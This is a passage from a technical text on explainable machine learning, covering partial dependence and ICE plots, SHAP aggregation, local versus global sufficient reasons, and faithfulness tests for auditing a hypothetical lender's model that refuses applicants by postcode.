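If f is the standard, Apley's partial dependence curves were right about the tree, which does give those outputs for those inputs, but wrong about the process that generated the data. Suppose again that all high earners, and only high earners, live in postcode Z. Model B's postcode condition then never affects a real applicant, but partial dependence still shows the gap between 1/4 and 3/8. Whether that gap is a false alarm depends on whether the auditor also wants to know about future applicants.

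### Opposite effects that cancel

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated an outcome with this rule, where each feature ranges from −1 to 1:

Y = 0.2·X₁ − 5·X₂ + 10·X₂·[1 if X₃ ≥ 0, otherwise 0] + noise

Goldstein and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on 1,000 simulated points in which raising X₂ by one lowers Y by 5 when X₃ is negative and raises it by 5 otherwise. At X₂ = 1, Y is about −5 for half the population and +5 for the other half, and at X₂ = −1 these values are swapped. The two halves cancel, so the average Y is zero at every value of X₂. The model's partial dependence plot for X₂ suggested no meaningful relationship with Y.

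Their remedy is the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which draws one curve per person instead of averaging them. The curves for X₂ formed two bundles, one rising and one falling. Permutation importance would also have shown that X₂ matters to the model. For a model that had learned the rule exactly, shuffling X₂ would raise the mean squared error from 1 to about 17.7. ALE doesn't solve this problem, because both kinds of averaged curve are flat if f = x₁·x₂ and the features are independent.

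Another remedy is to split the population. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger and Wright, 2023) searches for regions where a feature affects everyone in a similar way, and draws a curve for each region. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals. One curve per feature explained 70.3% of the variance in the network's outputs. Splitting raised this to 90.2%, mostly because the network predicts two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on days off.

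### Hansen and Loftus on fairness audits

Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, argue that partial dependence and ICE plots are a weak basis for fairness audits by an outsider with black-box access. They note that the plots depend on the data used to draw them, so a biased sample can hide unfairness. The plots also cover only the model's explicit inputs, so a model can discriminate through a proxy for gender even if there is no gender curve to draw. Averaging can hide interactions, and the auditor doesn't know in advance whether the model has any. When some people drop out before the data is collected, the curves may reflect associations that aren't causal.

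Their simulation has 2,000 job seekers, with 63% of one gender group applying compared with 23% of the other. Experience grows with age at different rates in the two groups, and being older improves the chance of an interview in one group but reduces it in the other. When a model uses only experience, the curve depends on whether they train the model on the applicants or on the whole population. When a model also uses age and gender, they show that an auditor has to examine the features together, because a single curve for everyone can hide how the groups differ.

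The plots hide interactions because they average effects, not because they rely on black-box access. Hansen and Loftus concede that ICE plots help "somewhat", and the group-by-group curves in their simulation need only black-box access. In an ICE plot of postcode for Model B, seven of the eight curves are flat and the eighth, which represents Ben's case, drops from approve to refuse. Such a curve is harder to spot when there are thousands of curves and few people are affected, and an ICE plot doesn't identify which other feature reverses an effect.

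The defender can also partly answer the point about data. Training on applicants and training on the whole population produce two different models, and each curve may describe its own model correctly. The unfairness comes from how the employer collected its data, which no account of f could reveal.

The critics are right about proxies. Suppose the lender replaces the applicant's postcode with their nearest branch, and one branch serves all of postcode Z and nowhere else. The lender still refuses Ben, and the auditor has no postcode curve to inspect. A curve for the branch would show the drop, but the auditor would need a map to see that the branch stands in for postcode Z.

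Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, add such outside knowledge by combining black-box queries with a separate causal model of how the inputs affect one another. In their example, parental income lowers graduates' salaries directly but raises school funding, which raises salaries. Moving parental income from 0 to 1 lowers the expected salary by 1 if funding stays fixed, and raises it by 1 if funding responds. They prove that partial dependence shows only the direct effect, with funding held fixed. So two of the critics still query the black box, but they add causal assumptions that the auditor has to defend separately, because no number of queries to f can confirm them.

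## Whether local explanations add up to a global one

Local and global explanations describe the same f, so an auditor who has no global explanation might instead collect local ones until they cover the model.

1. Every output has a correct local explanation.
2. A global explanation concerns all the outputs.
3. So enough local explanations make a global one.

People also draw global conclusions from local explanations without arguing for the inference. In the user study *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants read global information into local explanations and vice versa.

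For Model B, the argument works. These five sufficient reasons, each from a different applicant, settle all sixteen decisions:

- Clean record and high income: approve.
- Clean record, stable job and an address outside postcode Z: approve.
- No clean record: refuse.
- Low income and unstable job: refuse.
- Low income and postcode Z: refuse.

Every applicant fits at least one line, so the five local explanations together are an exact global one. But someone had to pick the right five applicants and check that their explanations covered everyone. Ben and his counterpart outside postcode Z (same income, job and record) are the only applicants for whom every sufficient reason includes the postcode. If the collection skips both of them, its explanations may never mention the postcode.

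### Is there always a correct local explanation?

For sufficient reasons there is, since a complete input is always one. Attributions are more doubtful. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a model that switches between two formulas:

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ if x₆ < 0, and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ if x₆ > 0

For someone with a negative x₆, changing x₃ alone does nothing. Yet the SHAP score of x₃ is generally not zero, even with independent features and exact computation. Half of the orders in which SHAP reveals the features put x₃ before x₆, when the second formula is still a possibility, so the score comes to

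φ₃ = ½ · P(X₆ > 0) · a₃ · (x₃ − E[X₃])

Amoukou and Brunel found a similar problem in LIME and count such scores as errors. Ana's small postcode score under Model B, −5/192, arises in the same way.

This fault is partly a benefit for an auditor. Under Model B, all sixteen applicants have a postcode score of at least 1/64 in size, so one exact SHAP explanation of any applicant would show that the model uses the postcode. This is possible because SHAP uses the model's output for all sixteen applicants, who cover every combination of the four yes-or-no features, to explain one of them, so it isn't really a local calculation. In practice, the scores are usually estimates, and a reader could easily dismiss 1/64 as noise.

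### When local explanations do add up

Bassan and colleagues proved that local explanations exactly determine one kind of global explanation, the global sufficient reason. Their proof uses contrastive reasons. A set of features is a local contrastive reason for an applicant if changing those features can change the output. For Ben, income is one such set and postcode is another.

Every global sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every applicant. If it shared none with one of them, that applicant's output could change while every feature in the global set stayed fixed, which a global sufficient reason rules out. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every contrastive reason is a global sufficient reason, because no applicant's output can change unless a feature in the set changes.

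A hitting set for a list of sets shares at least one element with every set on the list. Bassan and colleagues give the example of {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}. No single feature is in all three, but {2,4} shares a feature with each, so it is a smallest hitting set. The smallest global sufficient reason is the smallest hitting set for the contrastive reasons of all inputs.

Their example shows how hitting sets work, but its three sets can't be the full list for a real model. {1,4} and {2,5} also hit all three, so the model would have several smallest global reasons, when it can have only one. The list is missing sets with a single feature. Suppose that changing features 1 and 2 together changes an output, and that we change feature 1 first. If the output changes at that step, changing feature 1 alone is enough for the original input. If it changes only at the second step, changing feature 2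 alone is enough for the half-altered input. A full list therefore has a single-feature set inside every larger one. The smallest hitting set contains exactly these single features, so there is only one.

Every feature is therefore either necessary for at least one input or redundant for all of them. A feature is necessary for an input if it is in every sufficient reason for that input, which is true exactly when changing that feature alone would change the output. The postcode is necessary for Ben in Model B and redundant for everyone in Model A.

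### Why the minimal global reason is unique

Bassan and colleagues prove uniqueness by showing that the overlap of two global sufficient reasons is itself a global sufficient reason. The idea is to combine two applicants:

1. Let S₁ and S₂ be global sufficient reasons, and let x and z be any two applicants who have the same values on the features in both sets.
2. Construct a third applicant with x's values on S₁ and z's values on S₂. These can't conflict, because x and z agree wherever the sets overlap.
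3. The third applicant matches x on S₁, so f gives both the same output.
4. The third applicant also matches z on S₂, so f gives those two the same output.
5. Therefore x and z have the same output, and the features in the overlap were enough to guarantee it.

If a model had two different minimal sets, their overlap would be a smaller sufficient set, so neither would have been minimal.

Local reasons don't add up to a global one, because a reason that is sufficient for one input need not be sufficient for another. Even a single input can have several unrelated reasons. Dora's refusal under Model A had two minimal reasons with no feature in common. Bassan and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that outputs "yes" when at least half of its features are "yes". With twenty features, an input of twenty yeses has 184,756 minimal sufficient reasons, one for each way to choose ten features.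 The model has only one minimal global reason, which contains all twenty features.

An exact global reason can easily include nearly every feature, which makes it uninformative. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) therefore study a version that tolerates some changes in the output. They fix a set of features S, redraw the rest at random, and measure how often the output stays the same, averaged over all inputs. S counts as a global reason if this average is at least a chosen threshold δ. They prove that the minimal global reason is then no longer unique, and that the number of minimal global reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features.

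It already fails for Model B. With δ at 0.92, there are two minimal global reasons: income, record and job, or income, record and postcode. Each keeps the output the same 93.75% of the time. A lender could truthfully publish the first and leave out the second. With δ at 0.9, income and record are enough, so the reason would not mention the postcode.

### Ten random explanations

An auditor who had a list of the decisive features for every possible input could merge the lists to get the exact global set. But a model with fifty yes-or-no features has more than a quadrillion possible inputs, so in practice auditors work from a sample.

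Suppose each explanation lists the features that would change the applicant's decision if changed alone. In Model B, the postcode appears for 2 of the 16 applicants, Ben and his counterpart. If the auditor reads explanations for ten random applicants, the chance of never seeing the postcode is

(14/16)¹⁰ = 0.875¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

About one audit in four would miss it. The auditor would need 35 explanations to bring that chance below 1%. If the postcode were decisive for only one applicant in a thousand, an audit of ten explanations would miss it 99% of the time, and the auditor would need about 4,600 to bring the chance down to 1%.

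It also takes far fewer local explanations to prove discrimination than to rule it out. One explanation like Ben's proves that the model uses the postcode. Unless they cover every input, thousands of explanations that don't mention the postcode show only that cases where it is decisive are probably rare.

### Averaging the scores

Instead of reading explanations one by one, analysts often average them. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, define the usual summary as the mean absolute SHAP value:

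Φᵢ = E[ |φᵢ(x)| ]

The absolute value matters because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel. In Model B, each feature's signed scores average exactly zero.

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value in Model B | Ben's SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 0.31 | +0.18 |
| High income | 0.19 | −0.32 |
| Stable job | 0.06 | +0.06 |
| Postcode Z | 0.06 | −0.23 |

The postcode comes joint last in the average, but it has the second-largest score for Ben, at almost four times its average size. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that a single importance number conflates the size of an effect with the number of people it affects, and that a feature with low global importance can be among the most important for one person. It suggests plotting each person's score as a separate dot, which shows the spread and, with colour, the direction. According to *φ-Table* (2025), the usual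 format is still a ranking by size, with nothing on direction, uncertainty or fidelity. In the table's first column, a stable job and an address in postcode Z look the same, although one helps applicants and the other hurts them.

A score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a model with two features whose data all lie on a ring. The output depends on both features, yet the first one's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. The SHAP calculation combines one data point's value for a feature with other points' values for the rest, so it evaluates the model at points off the ring, where no data exist. The researchers chose the model's outputs at those points so that the first feature's SHAP values on the ring would be zero.

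Their fix is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing any SHAP values, which fills in the missing combinations. They prove that a feature whose score is zero across all these combinations can't affect the output on any of them, and that a small average after shuffling limits how much the output can depend on the feature. Model B's sixteen equally common applicants already include every combination, so its averages don't have this problem.

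### Explanations for subgroups

An analyst can also explain a model's decisions for a group of applicants, rather than for one applicant or all of them. *VINE* (2019) treats these regional explanations as exceptions to the global pattern, which applies unless a case falls in a particular group. In Model B, living in postcode Z lowers the approval rate by 1/8 overall. The gap is 1/4 among people with low incomes. It is 1/2 among those who also have a clean record and 1 among those who have a stable job as well, so three splits are enough to get from the average effect to the rule that refused Ben.

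In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) automate the search for groups by repeatedly splitting the data where two kinds of explanation disagree. On a bike-rental model, they compared each case's own effect curve with the average curve. Allowing up to two groups left 30% of the original disagreement, up to four left 12%, and up to eight left 4%. They warn that the method needs many groups if effects change smoothly instead of abruptly. By default, the method also requires at least 20 data points per group. In their samples of 1,000, a minority below 2% therefore couldn't get its own group, even though a discrimination audit might be looking for a minority that small.

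Amoukou and Brunel produce local explanations from groups of data points. They measure how much worse the prediction for each point gets when they retrain the model without a given feature, then group points with similar results and give every member its group's average score. This avoids crediting a feature for what it does in a distant part of the model, provided that the members of a group are alike. However, as with permutation importance, an auditor would need to use f's own outputs as the target.

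### Checking a pattern on many cases

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, accept that people will generalise from a few explanations and ask them to write the generalisation down as a testable rule. A rule states which words it applies to and what range their scores should fall in. Three measures describe its quality:

- Coverage is the share of all words the rule applies to.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the stated range.
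- Sharpness is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen score would fall outside the range, so a vague rule gets a low value.

One example is a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48 and "for" had almost none, so a reader might conclude that strongly positive words get high scores and filler words don't matter. Stated as a rule, the first part of that conclusion is that words more positive than "memorable" score at least 0.48. This held for 3.1% of the words the rule covered. For the rule to hold 90% of the time, the range had to be widened to between −0.01 and 1, which shows little more than that the score is usually not negative. The rule that filler words score between −0.05 and 0.05 held 64% of the time.

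Reading more explanations didn't help much. Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of choosing ten explanations and extracting rules about positive words and filler words, but only one of the rules was more than 80% valid. They then spent about three hours writing nine rules from 300 sentences. Together the rules covered every word and were 89.4% valid on 1,910 new sentences, but a random score would fit them about 75% of the time. They describe their understanding of the scores as crude.

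The exercise did turn up things that a casual reader would miss, such as filler words that sometimes counted for more than strongly emotional ones. *Unpacking black-box models* (Zewe, 2022) suggests a possible use in auditing. Someone who suspects gender bias could write a rule that male pronouns raise the score and female pronouns lower it, then test it on the whole dataset. But ExSum compares rules with SHAP scores, not with f, so a rule with perfect validity would perfectly summarize the explanations, including any faults they have.

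### From global to local

A provider could also publish a global explanation and leave applicants to work out their own cases, but whether this works depends on the kind of explanation. *Why this and not that?* (2025) separates two meanings of "global": a conditional rule that explains any input satisfying it, and an account of the whole classifier. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) defines the conditional kind, calling a formula a global sufficient reason for an outcome if every input that satisfies it gets that outcome. "Low income and postcode Z" is such a formula for refusal, and it explains Ben's case and three others without further work. Model B's complete rule explains every applicant's case, but only after someone puts in the applicant's values and drops the conditions that make no difference.

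The weaker global explanations don't apply as well to individual cases. Model B's minimal global set contains all four features. By definition it is also a sufficient reason for Ana's outcome, but it includes her job and postcode, which aren't needed to explain it. The average effect of living in postcode Z doesn't match the effect on any individual, because for each person the address either decides the outcome or makes no difference.

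A surrogate can give the right output but the wrong explanation. The two-question surrogate for Model B approves people with a clean record and a high income, so it correctly refuses Ben. But the explanation drawn from it would be that a low income always leads to refusal, which is false of Model B.

People seem to find the step from global to local hard as well. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), 78 participants tried to predict the outputs of a model that classifies images. Those with no explanation were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for those with only a global explanation and 82% for those with both global and local explanations. No group saw local explanations alone, so the global ones may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

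## How to test explanations of conventional models

The image-classification experiment with 78 participants tested explanations by asking people to predict a model's outputs. Many tests involve no people at all. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded: real users do their real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients, and the tester measures whether the explanation helps.
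- Human-grounded: people, often not experts, do a simplified task, such as predicting what the model will output.
- Functionally grounded: nobody takes part, and a formal measure stands in for the quality of the explanation.

"Functionally grounded" refers only to the last of these. It differs from functional explainability, which a tester can check with or without people.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend tests that don't involve people mainly for kinds of model that human experiments have already validated. Researchers have not always waited for that validation. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications that introduce or use such tests, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and concluded that the field still has no standard protocol.

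The tests below suit a classifier paired with a separate tool that explains its predictions. They assume the tester can query the classifier freely, which an outside auditor often can't do.

### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (2018) introduced two tests for attributions in image recognition that need no human judges. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the input's features from most to least important, according to the explanation.
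2. Remove the top feature and record the model's score for its original output, such as the probability of "goldfish".
3. Keep removing features in order, recording the score each time.
4. Plot the scores and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good, because removing the features that mattered should make the score fall early. The insertion test instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order, so a large area is good.

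We can run both tests on Ben, whom Model B refuses. Here, removing a feature means averaging over both of its possible values. SHAP's scores rank income as the feature that pushes most strongly towards refusal, followed by postcode, job and record. The lender might prefer a ranking that puts the postcode last. The table gives the probability of refusal as the tester removes features.

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
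|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP's order | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 11/16 | 0.49 |
| Income, job, record, postcode | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 11/16 | 0.65 |

SHAP's order wins. It also wins the insertion test, by 0.93 to 0.74.

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark built from seven text datasets, uses simpler versions for explanations that pick out a set of features R. With s for the model's score:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

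sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because the output should suffer without R. Confusingly, *low* sufficiency is good, because R alone should preserve the output.

### What replaces a removed feature

A tester who removes a feature usually has to replace it with another value. Suppose the tester uses Ana's values instead of averaging. Removing Ben's postcode changes nothing, because Ana also lives in postcode Z, but removing his low income gets him approved. An explanation that cites only Ben's income would then get perfect scores for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

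This also happens with real tools. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value.

As with partial dependence, altered inputs may be unlike real ones. A photograph with black patches or a sentence with half its words missing may resemble nothing in the training data. If the model's score falls, the tester can't easily tell whether the model lost information it needed or reacted to the strangeness of the input. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion for this reason, since deletion starts from the real image while insertion, in its version, starts from a black one. However, only the early steps of a deletion test stay close to the real image. The preference also benefits the paper's own method, which does best on deletion, a test that favours sharply focused explanations.

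### Comparison with random features

Suppose the lender explains Ben's refusal by his income and job. This explanation is barely better than picking two of his features at random. Model B refuses 75% of the applicants who share his income and job, compared with 69% of all applicants and an average of 67% across the six possible pairs of features.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turn this comparison into a test for text classifiers:

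1. Keep the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest, and delete or replace the rest.
2. Calculate how much of the model's original score survives.
3. Do the same for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens.
4. Report the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

The formula for the second step is

retention = (score with the kept words − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

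By the same formula, Ben's income and job retain only 20% of the decision, while his income and postcode retain all of it.

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive, and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so these two words retain 79% of the signal. That is more than 46 of 50 random sets of words retain, a win rate of 92%. When Basu and Chakraborty replace the other words with words from other texts instead of deleting them, the same explanation's win rate is 68%.

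The deletion test covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, used as classifiers on four English tasks. The explanations came from attention weights or from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token. In 18 of the 56 settings, the win rate was below 50%, the level expected by chance. Two of the 18 were less than a point below 50%, too close to call worse than chance, but the lowest win rate was 29.5%. Most of the 18 used gradients, which often put the most weight on function words at the start of a sentence.

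Raw scores would have hidden this, because removing even randomly chosen words usually harms the output. In a further comparison on the reasoning steps of larger language models, raw comprehensiveness and the random comparison gave different results 53 times. In 49 of those, the explanation passed on the raw score but not on the random comparison.

The results also depended on whether the test deleted words or replaced them. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, explanations from attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, both methods gave about 77%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating agreement as strong evidence. When the two disagree, the tester can't tell which is right.

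They also compared the explanations with words that human annotators had marked as important. For three models on the sentence task, they found no correlation between agreement with the annotators and win rate (absolute value below 0.04). With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.14. Still, measuring agreement with annotators is no substitute for testing faithfulness.

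But an explanation can beat random features and still be only weakly faithful to the model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured faithfulness as a rank correlation, on which random attributions scored about 0. SHAP averaged 0.63 on house prices but only 0.29 on wine quality, and LIME showed a similar drop.

### When the metrics disagree

Model A refuses Dora, who has a blemished record, a low income and an unstable job. An explanation that lists only her record has perfect sufficiency, because Model A refuses everyone with a blemished record. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because Model A would still refuse her based on her income and job if her record were removed. Both results are correct, since her record was enough for the refusal but not necessary for it.

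*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) adds a third metric, infidelity, which is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. The paper constructs a four-feature model and three explanations of the same output.

| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
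|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one metric, so a supplier who chose the metric after seeing the results could call any of them the most faithful.

Metrics also disagree outside constructed examples. *DocXEval* (2026), which ranked explanation methods for models that read documents, found moderate correlations between some faithfulness metrics, but two metrics didn't correlate with any of the others. Those two also gave unreliable results in statistical tests, so they may just be bad metrics. A metric can also be biased towards the tool it resembles. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a check on whether the scores add up to the change in output, which SHAP passes by design.

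Shanklin and colleagues argue that the term "faithful" does not specify which altered inputs to compare, what response from the model supports the explanation, or how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can settle some of these choices. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and they examined one bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons by their Shapley-style scores. They found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but not others.

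This puts a burden on the tester, who has to pick the metric before running it and defend the choice.

### Planted rules

Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when an explanation looks odd, people can't tell whether the tool failed or accurately described an odd model. A tester who plants a rule in the model knows what the explanation should contain.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested seven decision models this way. Decision models are a new kind of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. In each case, the model received a routine medical note and a rule about code words. For example, one note described a minor sunburn and contained the word "saffron", and under the rule any note containing "saffron" needed immediate care. In some of the 300 cases, any one of two or three words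 triggered the rule, while in others the rule required two words together.

Delaunay first checked whether the models followed the rules. The smallest followed them 0% of the time when choosing from several answers and 7% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The next smallest followed them 23% and 55% of the time. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the rules in 85% to 96% of cases, although they often responded to words like "velvetwood" as if they were the code word "velvet". Without this check, a tester would have blamed the tools for failing to find rules that the small models weren't using.

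Delaunay then ran the tools on cases where the model had followed the rule. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were code words. Leave-one-out scores each word by how far the output falls when the tester removes only that word.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Either of two words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
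| Any of three words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Both of two words | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

Leave-one-out fails on "either" rules because the remaining code word keeps the probability close to 1. The same thing happened without a planted rule, in a note about a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech. Removing any one word changed the probability of "immediate" by less than 0.01, and leave-one-out ranked "glasses" among the top five words. Yet on ordinary notes, leave-one-out agreed best with the clinically relevant words, so it is another example of a plausible method that is less faithful.

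SHAP finds both code words but gives them equal credit whether the rule says "or" or "and". Four queries can settle that. With v for the model's output when only the listed words remain:

interaction = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

For a perfectly followed "or" rule this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for an "and" rule it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The sign was correct in 98% to 100% of cases.

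The notes were synthetic, the rules were simple, and the tools explained at most six cases per kind of rule for each model. A tool that passes may still miss a postcode rule that a lender's model learned from data. A failure is more informative, because a tool that can't find an "or" rule the testers already know about probably won't find one in a model whose rules are unknown.

### Equally accurate models

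A planted rule gives the correct explanation for one model only. Suppose half of the applicants like Ben would repay. Model A approves them all and Model B refuses them all, so each model is wrong about half, and the two are equally accurate. Both approve an otherwise identical applicant who lives outside postcode Z. Ben's job and record are therefore enough for approval under Model A, but Model B also requires an address outside postcode Z.

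A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) shows how comparing explanations with a supposedly correct one can hide differences between models in such a set. One linear model might give two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another might give them weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Metrics that check only the signs and order of the scores will give any explanation the same grade for both models, although the first model depends relatively more on the first feature.

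Their alternative, AXE, asks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's output:

1. For one input, take the n features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the k data points that are most similar to the input on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for those points.
4. Repeat for every input and report the share of correct predictions.

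AXE compares its predictions with the model's outputs rather than the true outcomes, so it can distinguish between equally accurate models. It also uses only real data points, which avoids strange altered inputs but means it provides no information about people unlike those in the data.

It can also pass an incomplete explanation. Model B refuses three of the four applicants who share Ben's income and job, so those two features correctly predict his refusal even without his postcode. But a tool that named income and job for everyone would fail on Ben's counterpart, because those features predict a refusal for him too and Model B approves him.

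### The fidelity of a surrogate

Local tests examine one output at a time. The basic global measure is a surrogate's fidelity, the share of inputs on which its output matches the model's. The tester should calculate fidelity on inputs that were not used to build the surrogate, because a large decision tree can memorise its training examples and match the model perfectly on them but fail to match it on other inputs.

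*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) extends this idea to attributions by building a predictor from them and comparing it with the model on unseen data. It also reports how closely the model resembles an additive one. If it doesn't resemble one closely, no additive explanation could have scored well, so a low score doesn't show that the attribution method is at fault.

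As a surrogate for Model B, Model A has a fidelity of 15/16, or 93.75%, although it omits the postcode rule. A surrogate that refused everyone would score 68.75%, so part of Model A's high score comes from easy cases. A small test could also miss the omission. In a random sample of 20 unseen applicants, the chance that nobody resembles Ben is (15/16)²⁰, or about 28%, and the measured fidelity would then be 100%.

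Breaking the score down by group shows where the problem lies.

| Group | Fidelity of Model A to Model B |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 15/16 |
| Outside postcode Z | 8/8 |
| In postcode Z | 7/8 |
| In postcode Z with a low income | 3/4 |
| In postcode Z with a low income and a clean record | 1/2 |
| In postcode Z with a low income, a clean record and a stable job | 0/1 |

The tester has to think of the right groups, and with fifty features there are too many combinations to try. The tester can instead train a small decision tree to predict where the model and the surrogate disagree, or change only the postcode for each applicant and see whether the output changes. When the postcode is changed, Model B gives a different answer for two of the sixteen applicants and Model A for none, so the surrogate doesn't capture some effect of postcode. For this second check, the tester has to suspect that postcode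 matters but doesn't have to guess who is affected.

### Asking people to predict the model

A surrogate with perfect fidelity can still be useless to people if, like the 4,096-leaf tree, it is too large to keep in mind. To test whether people can use an explanation, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest forward simulation, in which people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. A prediction should count as correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. In a second version, people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

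A study that tests explanations needs a control group. In the image-classification experiment, participants with both kinds of explanation scored only 13 points higher than those with none. The choice of inputs matters as much, because someone who knows only Model A's rule would seem to understand Model B unless the tester included Ben among the inputs.

Researchers sometimes use language models in place of people. Delaunay had four language models predict the decisions of a small decision model on 55 notes, without showing them the planted rules. The strongest was right 80% of the time, both with no explanation and with SHAP scores. Its accuracy reached 98% when the explanation also showed whether pairs of words worked as "or" or "and". Another model's accuracy rose from 75% to 96%, but the other two barely improved, so a poor result may reflect a weak predictor rather than a weak explanation.

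### Precision and coverage

A language model can also run explanation tools on another model and write up the results. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for these write-ups that uses Crafter, an open-world game. It includes three game-playing models trained with different priorities: finding diamonds, hoarding items and not attacking monsters. In each of 41 scenarios, a language model answers a question such as why the player is making a pickaxe and not a sword.

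A second language model turns the answer into five predictions, each about what the player will do after a particular change to the game. The benchmark then makes each change and runs the player. The score is the share of predictions that come true, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

Write-ups by a language model working without a structured process or any verification scored 0.14, even though a language-model judge gave them 0.99 for fluency and 0.85 for informativeness. The best existing approach, a dashboard of tool outputs, scored 0.20. Kim and colleagues' method, which queries the player to check doubtful claims before including them, scored 0.46. Replacing those checks with general reflection on the draft lowered the score to 0.18. The method has some advantage because it checks claims in much the same way as the benchmark scores them.

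As with anchors, precision (how often an explanation is right) is separate from coverage (how much of the model's behaviour it addresses), and these scores measure only precision. If the lender says only that it refuses everyone without a clean record, that statement has perfect precision for Model B. It covers half of all applicants and explains eight of the eleven refusals, but not the other three, including Ben's. Someone can get a high precision score by saying little, so Kim and colleagues advise reading their score alongside informativeness. However, a judge's rating of informativeness is a much weaker check than counting the inputs an explanation covers.

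They also warn that on familiar datasets, such as those lenders use, a language model may predict the outputs correctly because it knows the task, whatever the explanation says. Most people could guess, for example, that a lender refuses applicants with bad records. A fair test needs cases where the model being explained does something that general knowledge would not predict.

### A protocol

A good result for one kind of explanation doesn't carry over to the other, so the tester should run two sets of tests.

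For local explanations:

1. Decide whether the explanation has to show what was enough for the output, what the output depended on, or how much each feature contributed. Choose the metric accordingly, before seeing any results.
2. Run the test with at least two ways of replacing removed features, and compare the results with random sets of the same size.
3. Plant "or" and "and" rules, confirm that the model follows them, and check whether the tool finds them.
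4. Repeat the evaluation using only real data points, and report any disagreement.

For global explanations:

1. Measure fidelity on unseen inputs, and compare it with the fidelity of always giving the most common output.
2. Break the result down by group, and search for patterns in the disagreements.
3. Change each sensitive feature alone, and check that the explanation predicts every change in the model's output.
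4. Report precision and coverage separately.
5. Ask people to predict outputs with and without the explanation, including cases where the model behaves unexpectedly.

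## Which classes of model make explanations computable

The tests in that protocol cover only a sample of a model's behaviour, so they can't prove that the postcode never matters. A proof has to cover every possible applicant. Sixteen applicants are easy to check, but 60 yes-or-no features allow more than a quintillion. Whether a computer can still find an exact explanation then depends on the kind of model.

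Barceló and colleagues proposed in 2020 to use this as a measure of interpretability. They take a question such as "Is there a sufficient reason for this output with at most three features?" and ask how fast the work of answering it grows with the size of the model. Class C₁ is more interpretable than class C₂, for a question Q, if

- Q for models in C₁ belongs to a complexity class K₁,
- Q for models in C₂ is at least as hard as everything in a class K₂, and
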